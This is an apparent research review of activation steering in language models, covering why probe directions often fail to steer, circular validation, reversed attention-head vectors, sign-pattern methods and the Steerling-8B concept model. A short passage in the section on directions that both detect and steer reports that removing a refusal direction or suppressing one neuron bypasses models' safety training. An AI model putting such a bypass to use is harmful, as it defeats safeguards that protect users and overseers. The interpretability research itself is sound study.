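The perfect detector steers backwards, and the vector that steers correctly detects the concept barely better than guessing. Detection requires the −10 to cancel n. But when we add the detector's vector to the activation, the −10 causes a large change in n, which affects any component sensitive to n.

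The effect of adding w depends on r. It raises the component's response by 1 if r = (1, 0), and doesn't change it if r = (1, 0.1). If the component cancels n exactly as the detector does, the response rises by 101. The detector's accuracy doesn't show which of these components the model contains.

Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same possibility with a drawing of two elongated ellipses, one for each class. A straight line separates the ellipses, but their scores overlap along the direction that would move one onto the other.

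### Circular validation

Adding αw to an activation h raises the detector's score w·h by α|w|², which is positive for any nonzero w and positive α. If researchers steer along a detection direction and then check the result with the same detector, the score will always rise, even if w is random and the model's text stays the same. This check is circular because it measures the edit, not its effect on the model's output. Flipping and erasing have the same problem, since their formulas also fix the new score in advance.

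A random-direction control makes the problem worse here, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to w. It barely changes the detector's score, which makes w look effective by comparison. In the two-number example, adding (10, 1), which has the same length as w, leaves the detector's score unchanged but raises the component's response by 10.2. Someone who looked only at the detector's score would conclude that w works and that (10, 1) does nothing.

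The circularity can be harder to spot when the detector differs from the steering vector. A second probe trained on similar texts will probably have similar weights, and if they were (1, −9), its score would still rise by 91. The score of a detector at a later layer can also rise just because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Researchers who use the detector's score to choose the steering strength have the same problem, even if they never report that score.

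A valid test must therefore measure an outcome that the edit doesn't determine by arithmetic alone, such as the probability of a particular answer, or a rating of the text by people or by a judge model without access to the activations.

### Code fences and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared a behaviour that a single direction both detected and steered with one for which a single direction did not do both. Both experiments used Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

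The first behaviour was wrapping JSON, a text format for data, in code fences, which are rows of backticks that mark a block of code. The model did this whenever it was asked for JSON. Its output matrix contains one vector for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. To find a direction, Galeone and colleagues subtracted the vector for the fence from the vector for an opening brace. This direction separated answers with fences from answers without them. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 removed the fences from all the answers, which remained correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

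The second behaviour was making up facts about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUC of 1.000. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question also reached an AUC of 1.000. But adding this difference to the model's activations made the model refuse less often and invent more, when it should have made the model more cautious.

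Galeone and colleagues then built a detection direction from the output matrix by subtracting the average vector for confident opening words such as "The" from the average for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". This direction separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. Steering with it at a strength of 15 reduced the share of made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent. They built a refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the new detection direction (an angle of about 83 degrees) and −0.06 with the mean difference.

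That small negative value partly explains why the mean difference steered backwards. At layer 25, activations for invented entities were on average 24.9 units lower along the refusal direction than activations for real ones. Adding the mean difference therefore moves an activation away from refusal.

The detector and the intervention had different targets, which makes the result less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests. The labels recorded whether an entity exists, while steering succeeded if the model refused to answer. This model usually answered questions about invented entities, so a vector that makes a question look more like one of these need not produce a refusal. In the JSON experiment, the detector and the intervention both targeted the fences. A closer parallel to that experiment would use only questions about invented entities and compare those the model refused with those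 it answered.

### Rotating towards refusal

To combine detection with control, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction towards the refusal direction:

v(θ) = w cos θ + u sin θ

Here w is the detection direction built from the output matrix, u is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to w, and both have length one. At θ = 15 degrees, v = 0.97w + 0.26u.

At a strength of 15, this vector raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent on 30 new questions about entities with obviously invented names. On 30 subtler new questions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", it raised them from 13 to 60 per cent. The model wrongly refused one of 55 new questions about real things.

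The improvement was measured against no steering at all, so it is unclear whether the rotation caused it. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 60 per cent of the questions without steering, 85 per cent with the unrotated detection direction and 90 per cent with the 15-degree rotation. The last two results differ by one question. The test also does not support the paper's statement that the detection direction "barely steers", because that direction produced more refusals than the perpendicular part of the refusal direction did by itself (80 per cent). Running the unrotated direction on the 115 questions would show what the rotation adds.

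The steering strengths did not transfer between models. Gemma-2-2B-it needed a strength of 15, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B needed 5. Llama-3.2-1B already refused every question about an invented entity, so it was steered the other way, and at a strength of −1 it made up answers 80 per cent of the time. The strengths still differ when divided by the typical length of each model's activations, with ratios from 0.02 to 0.21. The results for Llama and Qwen come from only 15 invented and 15 real entities per model. Gemma-2-9B had nearly the same angle between its directions as the 2B model, but the same intervention had much less effect on it.

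### Why the angle does not predict steering

An angle can be computed without generating text, so it would be a useful way to predict whether a detector will steer. The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four chat models, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions in a space of this size. Training Gemma-2-2B into a chat model changed the cosine only from 0.1197 to 0.1200.

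Galeone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cosine does not predict steerability. When they computed a direction for code fences from activations instead of from the output matrix, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the fences, even though this behaviour was easy to steer. The apparent agreement in the JSON experiment came from using one vector in both roles.

The angle also depends on the detector. The two directions for detecting invented entities both worked almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. Models with similar angles still behaved very differently. Llama refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma-2-2B-it made up most of its answers.

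The two-number example shows why: the effect of adding w depends on r, which does not enter into the angle between w and a.

Galeone and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The JSON direction had an AUC close to 1, while the refusal direction distinguished invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. With just two behaviours, this is more a description than a tested rule. It also addresses only whether the same vector can both detect and steer. A vector that detects a behaviour badly can still steer it easily, as vector a does in the example.

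### Mean differences that steer backwards

The cancellation in the two-number example explains the failures of trained probes better than those of mean differences, because taking the mean difference averages out n and leaves a vector along a, the direction that steers correctly.

This holds more generally for any component whose response is linear in the activation. Adding the mean difference changes the response by

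r·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = r·μ⁺ − r·μ⁻

which is the component's average response to texts with the concept minus its average response to texts without it. A mean difference taken from the whole residual stream can therefore push such a component the wrong way only if the component already responds less when the concept is present.

However, reversed mean differences are common in the outputs of attention heads. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed a mean difference for the output of each head in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Their five concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction by people).

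They steered one head at a time on multiple-choice questions, using only heads that detected the concept well, generally with an AUC of at least 0.85. In all 15 model-concept pairs, they found heads whose mean-difference vector suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One head in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but wealth-seeking answers became steadily less likely as the steering strength rose. Earlier studies had found single inputs that respond the wrong way. These vectors reverse the average effect, so a developer can use them by changing the sign.

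For the main analysis, Torop and colleagues chose the three strongest reversed vectors and the three strongest normal ones in each pair, so those 90 vectors can't be used to estimate how common reversal is. A fuller count for Gemma can, because it includes every head and layer output that detected a concept well enough, summed over the five concepts. The effect size is the difference between the highest average concept score reached by pushing one way and the lowest reached by pushing the other.

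| Steered location | Vectors tested | Reversed, effect ≥ 0.1 | Normal, effect ≥ 0.1 | Reversed, effect ≥ 0.5 | Normal, effect ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 95 | 21 | 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 |

Most heads had no clear effect in either direction, despite their high AUC. Among the heads with a clear effect, reversed vectors were nearly as common as normal ones. Reversal was rare and weak in layer outputs, which contain the whole residual stream.

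Torop and colleagues do not offer a mechanism for the reversal. One possibility that would fit the table is that some heads work against a concept when it is present, much as air conditioners run on hot days but cool the room. Suppose that when a text contains the concept, one head adds 3 to a later component's response and another subtracts 1, and that both add nothing otherwise. The second head's output is an excellent detector of the concept, but adding more of it lowers the response. Adding the mean difference for the whole residual stream raises the response by 2, because it includes both heads' contributions.

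*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head of roughly this kind in GPT-2. It lowers the probability of a word when earlier layers predict that word and it already appears in the text. No one has tested whether the reversed vectors come from such heads.

### Finding the reversed heads

To identify a reversed vector without generating text, Torop and colleagues look at attention heads in later layers. They add the vector to one head and measure how the concept scores of later heads change at the last token of a question. For a later head with output g and mean difference d′, the measure is

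κ(α) = (average change in d′·g) / (standard deviation of d′·g)

They compute κ at many steering strengths, take its slope, and average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well. A positive average means the later heads respond as if more of the concept were present, and a negative one means they respond as if less were. Measuring the steered head itself would have been circular, because steering must raise its score. The scores of later heads can rise or fall, because the model computes them from the altered residual stream.

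This measure separated the 45 reversed vectors from the 45 normal ones with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82 per cent of them correctly. These 90 vectors were the clearest cases in each pair, so accuracy on an ordinary head is probably lower. The test takes 74 seconds per head for Gemma, while generating text at the same strengths takes about an hour.

Torop and colleagues used the sign of each head's average slope to correct Inference-Time Intervention, a method Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023. The original method selects the heads that detect a concept best and pushes all of them in the direction associated with the concept. If some of these heads are reversed, they partly cancel the effect of the others. The corrected version reverses the push at every head with a negative average slope. A judge model scored open-ended answers from both versions, and the corrected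 one did better in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9 to 138 per cent. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

One comparison tested ways to make Gemma refuse more often. The unsteered model scored 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the original method raised this only to 2.48. Leaving the heads identified as reversed unsteered gave 2.73, and reversing the push at those heads gave 3.18. So these heads influence refusal, and the original method pushed them the wrong way. This is better evidence for the reversal than the test on later heads, because it measures the text the model generates.

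### Steering towards correct answers

Several studies found that steering in either direction had no useful effect. For a detector of wrong answers or wrong reasoning, this may be because no single vector contains what the model lacks.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of hallucination in seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked each model 500 trivia questions and computed the mean difference between activations for right and wrong answers. They added this difference as a vector just before the model answered, at six strengths from −3 to 3 standard deviations. This corrected no wrong answers in any model.

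This is weaker evidence of a gap between detection and steering than it looks. The probes were mediocre detectors, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better sign of error. Roy and colleagues consider two explanations: the direction correlates with hallucination without causing it, or a push at one token and one layer was the wrong intervention. For many of the questions, a simpler explanation is that the model lacked the answer. GPT-2 Small got only 13 per cent right, and a vector that means "be accurate" cannot supply a missing fact. Roy and colleagues also counted only corrected answers, so a push that made a model express doubt would have scored zero.

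In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by training a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The player combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, from which the player can subtract 75 to reach the target. A program can check whether the target is still reachable after each step, so every step had an exact label.

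By the end of the model's reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94. But steering made almost no difference. Among 256 problems, the best result from steering with the mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four. Steering along the probe direction in all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven.

Nwadike and colleagues also optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more probable. It corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong. This method used no detector, so a poor choice of detector cannot explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the correct move differs from puzzle to puzzle, and neither a signal that the current state is a dead end nor a fixed vector specifies which two numbers to combine. The result comes from a tiny model and samples too small to reveal an improvement of 1 or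 2 per cent, so it does not rule out steering the reasoning of larger models. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies that improved accuracy by steering narrower habits, such as how often a model reconsiders.

Behaviour that a model can already produce is easier to steer, but steering still often fails. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, tested whether models would interrupt a task to help someone in distress. At the best layer of each of three models, the mean-difference direction detected empathic text with an AUC of 0.996 to 1.00. Steering along that direction succeeded in 65.3 per cent of trials for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7 per cent for Phi-3-mini. For Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training, steering towards empathy succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials, but steering away from it produced empty or repetitive text.

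The direction therefore has some influence, but near-perfect detection in all three models did not predict how they would differ under steering. The test set had only 15 pairs of texts, and the study used random directions as a control for detection but not for steering. Cadile also reports that two layers of Qwen detected empathy equally well but one steered better, at 75 per cent against 58 per cent. In the paper's table, however, the layer that steered better also detected better, with an AUC of 1.000 against 0.964.

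### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a push into three factors, which makes it possible to say in which way a given vector fails. They measure a concept by the total probability that the model gives to words that express it. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(c) × corr(c, Jv)

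The matrix J describes how the logits change when the activation changes, so Jv lists how much the push changes each token's logit. The list c contains a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over all tokens, weighting each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is near zero if the push has almost no effect on the later layers or raises all logits equally. The second, responsiveness, depends on the text, not the vector. If the concept's words have a total probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. Only the third, alignment, can be negative, in which case the push suppresses the concept.

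For example, suppose the concept's words have a total probability of 5 per cent, and a push raises their logits by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. Capacity is then 0.109, responsiveness is 0.218 and alignment is 1. Their product is 0.024, so the predicted probability after the push is 7.4 per cent. The exact probability is 8.0 per cent, and the approximation gets worse for larger pushes.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect. At any one moment, the models' outputs were sensitive to only a few dozen directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the text. This may be why one vector can work on most inputs and have the opposite effect on others.

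Their results also support the account of probes from the two-number example. Probe directions had 38 per cent more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 90 per cent more than random directions. A probe's weights can include large components that help separate the training texts but have little effect on later layers.

If that is the cause, one remedy is to stop the probe from using those parts. Shafran and Geva trained probes using only directions that the later layers are sensitive to. These probes improved the median steering result by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and lost only 3 per cent in detection accuracy. Many directions can detect the same concept, so it is often possible to choose one that the model also responds to.

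### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a measure based on the output matrix predicted steering well, although the angle measured by Galeone and colleagues did not. Billa applied the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded how often the right answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible values each, a concept's best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering by mean difference, in each of five models. Adding the vector for "continent" in Llama-8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the effect was typically below 0.01.

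The two findings are compatible. The angle between a detector and a steering vector doesn't reflect what the rest of the model does with either. Billa's measure tests whether the output matrix already turns the activation into the right word. If it does, pushing the activation further in that direction should make the word more probable.

The measure also shows how a concept can be present but not available for steering. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could adjust activations so that the output matrix gave the right answer for more than 70 per cent of prompts in each of five tasks, including arithmetic and geography. Without the adjustment, it gave the right answer for none. Adding the mean difference had no effect on these tasks in the middle layers but worked at layer 22.

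Billa's tests cover only single-token answers, but a concept such as politeness has no single right word. Steering also doesn't always need a high score. In another of Billa's experiments, steering refusal worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B, and Marks and Tegmark changed whether LLaMA-2-13B judged statements to be true by intervening in its middle layers. In both cases, the later layers must have converted the concept into suitable words. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose a layer for factual answers, but a low score is not a good reason to give up on steering other concepts.

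### When one direction does both

Researchers noticed early that the best detectors are not always the best steering vectors. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) reported this for concepts such as humour and creativity, and noted that this contradicted earlier observations for truthfulness. But in many cases, the same direction works for both detection and steering.

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known case in which the same signal both detects a concept and steers it. According to Galeone and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that the mean difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts also controls refusal, so removing it stops the model from refusing. Kazemi and colleagues reported in 2026 that a single neuron can be enough. Suppressing one neuron in each of seven models, with up to 70 billion parameters, bypassed their safety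 training, and the neuron's activity detected harmful prompts about as well as Llama Guard 3, a model built for that task.

Beaglehole and colleagues used directions from classifiers to steer models between human languages, between programming languages and along a scale of product ratings. They call the success of these directions perhaps the most surprising aspect of their results, and they describe the link between detection and steering as a fundamental open question. When they steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, directions from linear and logistic regression worked better than mean differences, contrary to the two-number example. Cancelling unrelated variation must therefore do little harm in some cases, and it may help when the two piles of texts differ in ways unrelated to the concept.

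In most of the successful cases, the labels matched the model's own behaviour. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a vector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones also separates refusing from complying. For code fences, the label was the behaviour itself. Marks and Tegmark's model mostly classified true statements as true. By contrast, Gemma-2-2B-it usually answered questions labelled as being about invented entities, and the mean difference steered backwards there.

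This explanation does not account for the reversed attention heads, which detected the same concepts as the normal heads in the same models. Llama-3.2-1B refuses questions about invented entities and answers questions about real ones, so its labels match its behaviour. If the explanation is right, steering with the mean difference, which made Gemma invent more, should make Llama refuse questions about real places. Nobody seems to have tested this.

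## Methods that detect, flip and steer with the same representation

Researchers derived most of the vectors discussed so far using a method designed for one operation, then tried them on another. Three kinds of representation support more than one operation from the start: patterns of plus and minus signs, concepts that developers train into a model, and the model's own neurons. In all three, one part detects a concept and a different part steers it.

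### Concepts as patterns of signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) keep only the sign of each number in an activation. To find the pattern for a concept such as animals, they run the model on every word in its vocabulary, one at a time. They look for dimensions whose sign separates animal words from other words, and record which sign animal words usually have there. In Gemma 3-4B, a typical concept uses 41 of the 2,560 dimensions.

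A new activation's score is the share of these dimensions that have the expected sign. Suppose the expected signs for a concept on three dimensions are plus, minus and plus. An activation with values of 4.1, −0.2 and −3 on those dimensions scores 2/3. Finding and matching patterns requires only counting, with no gradient descent.

Unlike a direction, a sign pattern depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the activation space would rotate every direction with it but scramble the signs. The method therefore assumes that individual dimensions carry meaning, which linear methods don't need to assume. One control supports this assumption. Individual dimensions could detect nearly all of about 175 concepts in three trained models, but in untrained copies of these models they could detect none in two cases and 11 in the third.

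The average AUC over 153 concepts was 0.990 on single words not used to build the patterns, compared with 0.971 for the best feature of a sparse autoencoder. This test is easy, and much of the score probably reflects the identity of the word, since individual dimensions did about as well after the first layer or two as in the middle of the model. In running text, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.95.

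A harder test used words with two meanings. The vehicle pattern scored 0.93 on "train" in a sentence about vehicles and 0.45 in a sentence that used the word in another sense. Across four models, the sentence that used the word in the pattern's sense scored higher in 69 to 83 per cent of cases. Sometimes it scored lower, as with "copper", which scored 0.78 on the metal pattern where it meant the metal and 0.92 where it did not.

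Nalagatla and colleagues also used sign patterns to screen prompts for harm before the model answers. They built the pattern from words about weapons and violence, and report AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12 per cent of the layers across eight models. The test had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, which is too few to support a threshold for real traffic. The reported AUCs also take the better of two early layers for each model. For Mamba-2.8B, the AUC was 0.97 at one layer and 0.81 at the other.

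Better evidence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset. A count of signs fitted to its labels reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, and an ordinary linear probe fitted to the same labels reached 0.91 to 0.95. Most of the information a linear probe uses to detect toxicity therefore remains when the sizes of the numbers are discarded.

### Inverting a pattern

To invert a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues give each of its dimensions the sign opposite to the expected one and keep its size:

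h′ⱼ = −πⱼ|hⱼ|

Here hⱼ is one number in the activation and πⱼ is its expected sign, +1 or −1. In the example above, the activation (4.1, −0.2, −3) becomes (−4.1, 0.2, −3), whose signs all differ from the pattern. Like reflection about zero, this edit assumes that zero separates presence from absence, but it applies that assumption to each dimension separately.

They measured the average change in the logits of words that express the concept. As controls, they forced the same dimensions to match the pattern and inverted an equal number of random dimensions. The table shows results averaged over five concepts: animals, numbers, colours, food and countries.

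| Model | Pattern inverted | Pattern forced to match | Random dimensions inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

In 18 of the 20 cases, inversion lowers the concept's logits by far more than the random control does. The exceptions are animals in Mistral, where the logits fell by 1.9, compared with 1.2 for random dimensions, and countries in Qwen3-32B, where they rose by 1.2.

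These results show suppression rather than a flip. A flip needs a predicted new answer, but animals have no particular opposite concept. Nalagatla and colleagues recorded only how far the animal words fell, not which words replaced them, and they did not test whether the model still wrote fluently with the pattern inverted. Forcing the pattern to match also failed to introduce the concept. Their explanation is that the largest numbers on those dimensions usually have the expected sign already, which leaves little to change.

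The effect also depends on editing close to the output. In Qwen3-32B, inversion had no effect at layer 48 of 64 but worked at layer 60, although the pattern detected the concept about equally well at both (AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90). Nalagatla and colleagues think the layers in between rebuild the concept from earlier tokens. In Gemma, where the logits fell furthest, they edited the output of the last layer, so only the conversion to logits remained. That result therefore gives little evidence about how the model processes the concept before that point.

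Inverting a concept's whole pattern can damage other concepts, since two concepts share about 35 per cent of their dimensions and the shared ones are inverted too. When Nalagatla and colleagues inverted only the dimensions of another concept that the target concept did not share, the target was hardly affected. This is evidence that the damage comes from the overlap.

### Steering with a second pattern

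Because forcing the detection pattern did not produce the concept, Nalagatla and colleagues built a separate pattern for steering. They add up the output matrix's vectors for the concept's words and keep the signs of the sum. They then choose 150 to 300 of the numbers that the attention heads produce in each layer, picking those whose effect on the residual stream best matches this pattern. For each chosen number z, with target sign ρ and a minimum size m, the edit is

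z′ = z + max(0, m − ρz)ρ

This is the rule of activation capping, applied to single numbers instead of a direction.

After six tokens, a detector starts checking whether the concept has appeared in the text, and the program turns steering off permanently once the detector's score passes a threshold. The sign pattern in the residual stream was close to useless for this check at the layers being steered. Nalagatla and colleagues instead used signs in the attention layers' value vectors (the information that attention carries from one token to another), which gave an AUC of 0.82.

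Their measurements suggest that detection and control depend on two different quantities, although they describe them as two uses of one. A dimension's ability to detect a concept had a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11 with its role in the steering pattern. The dimensions with the strongest roles in steering detected the concept with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

The steering test gave each model four prompts for each of 12 concepts, making 48 trials of up to 30 new tokens each. A judge model counted a trial as a success only if the text referred to the concept and was at least as fluent as the unsteered continuation of the same prompt. Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B each succeeded in 37 trials (77 per cent), Qwen3-32B in 34 (71 per cent) and Qwen 3.5-4B in 29 (60 per cent). With 48 trials, a measured rate of 77 per cent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 63 to 87 per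 cent, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

Success also varied by concept. Across the four models, the method succeeded in 15 of 16 trials for food and 7 of 16 for body parts. For weapons, it succeeded in every trial with Gemma and Mistral but in none with Qwen3-32B. Nalagatla and colleagues tuned five settings for each model and used the same values for all 12 concepts, so tuning them for each concept might raise the success rate.

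The judge seems to have accepted continuations that contained a concept's name but not its intended meaning. The successes that Nalagatla and colleagues print include a continuation steered towards fruit that contains "the fruit of her labors", and one steered towards countries that describes someone walking out of a city "into the country". The success rates also need comparing with those for unsteered text, since a sentence that begins "Yesterday I went to the" could easily mention a supermarket without steering.

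Shuffling the signs in a target tests whether its pattern matters or any push of the same size would have the same effect. Nalagatla and colleagues ran this control on an image classifier and a sound classifier. The real pattern changed the classifier's answer to the target class every time, and the shuffled one never did. They do not report the same control for generated text. Even so, steering has more support than inversion, which nobody has evaluated by the text it produces.

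### Concepts trained into a model

A developer can also train a model to work with named concepts, instead of searching for them afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with its highest-confidence prediction.

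The training data needed concept labels, so a language model tagged millions of passages, and Guide Labs grouped the nearly 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, from broad subjects to tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled each passage in the whole training set, which has more than a trillion tokens.

A concept module sits between the last layer and the output matrix. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

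h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. For each concept i, the module computes a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 from the activation and multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ. The sum of these products is k̂. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model learns for itself. The last part, ε, is the remainder.

Since the output matrix is linear, each token's logit is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder, so the concepts behind a prediction can be listed without approximation. But the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. Suppose a token has a logit of 6, with 2.5 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the module had wrongly scored every named concept as 0, the remainder would contribute 3 and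 the logit would still be 6. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concept scores are right or that the prediction depends on them.

To make the model rely on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped part of the remainder during training, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later. In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the logits' total magnitude. That figure includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read. Removing the remainder would force every prediction through the concepts, but in a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36 to 31 per cent, and they kept the remainder.

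Madsen and colleagues measure detection by the concept loss, which is the logistic-regression loss averaged over all named concepts. The finished model has a concept loss of 0.002. This low value is hard to interpret because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. Their labelling model assigns about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to a passage, and a detector that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would also have a loss of about 0.002. An AUC for each concept would be much more informative.

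They also had a judge model rate how well the words that each concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This rating covers only the words the vectors promote, so it doesn't show whether the scores detect the concepts.

### Setting the strength for each concept

To steer Steerling, the program scales the concept's vector Kᵢ to length one, which gives a vector e, and adds γe to the activations of all blank tokens, from a chosen layer onwards. One unit of e raises some concepts' words much more than others', so the same γ would be too weak for one concept and too strong for another. Madsen and colleagues therefore set

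γ = τ / max(e·W_y)

where W_y is the output matrix's vector for token y, and the maximum is over the whole vocabulary. The target τ is the same for every concept. If a unit of e raises the logit of its most favoured word by 0.5 for one concept and by 2 for another, τ = 10 gives strengths of 20 and 5.

This rule replaces a search over strengths with a single calculation, but it assumes that the push affects the output only directly. The program adds the push at several layers, which changes what the later layers compute. The rule also gives the largest pushes to the concepts whose vectors affect the output least, and those pushes may be the most disruptive.

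For suppression, the program subtracts the vector and also lowers the logits directly:

ℓ′_y = ℓ_y − s × ReLU(e·W_y)

Here s is the strength, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Without ReLU, lowering a concept would raise every word that points the other way, so Steerling uses it to avoid producing an opposite when suppressing a concept. For the concept of academic and commercial publishing, those words included "problem" and "breakpoints". Of Steerling's operations, suppression has the weakest evidence, because the steering tests score only attempts to add a concept.

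### Steering had to be trained as well

Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 random concepts. A judge model rated each text from 0 to 2 for both the concept and quality, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the two average ratings. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and includes a third rating for following the instruction, so the scores are not comparable.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
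|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same with steering practice, steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Finished base model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After 1.2 trillion tokens of training with named concepts, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but produced much worse text. For about a third of the concepts, the module's own score stayed near zero at every steering strength.

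This is possible because the module detects a concept with one set of weights, which computes the score kᵢ from the activation, and writes it to the output with a separate vector, Kᵢ. If the weights for a concept were (1, 0) and its vector were (0, 1), adding the vector would leave the score unchanged. Ordinary training did nothing to connect the two, because it never included activations with a concept's vector added.

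Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to added concept vectors. It added the vectors during four short training phases of about 400 million tokens each, using two extra losses. One loss rewarded a high score for the added concept. A high score alone would have been the circular evidence described earlier, so the other loss rewarded the model for giving more probability to words that typically go with the concept.

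The fairest test of this practice compares two training runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in whether they included it. Including it raised the concept rating slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, and raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. Most of the improvement in the concept rating over the pretrained model came from ordinary further training, so the practice mainly helped the model keep writing well while being steered.

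The finished model scored 1.148, just below the 1.156 that prompting reached on the pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues do not report a prompting score for the finished model, but it would probably be higher too, because the later training raised all of the model's benchmark results. They also did not compare the built-in vectors with mean differences computed from Steerling's activations, so it is unknown whether vectors trained into the model steer better than vectors found afterwards. The judge was the same Mistral model that had named the concepts, so its ratings may be somewhat generous.

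Building concepts into Steerling gave every concept a name, a score and a vector, but this alone did not make concepts as easy to control as to read. Training on the intervention then improved how the model responded to it. The later instruction tuning, which turned the base model into an assistant, left out the two steering losses. The scores in the table are for the base model, so steering would need to be tested again on the assistant.

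### The cost in benchmark performance

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores, in per cent, with those of other open models of similar size. The averages cover seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
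| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's base model scores within about 10 per cent of its peers on average, but that average includes two weak models from 2023 and early 2024. The base model is 8 to 16 points behind the other three models in the table, and the gap grows to 18 to 22 points after instruction tuning.

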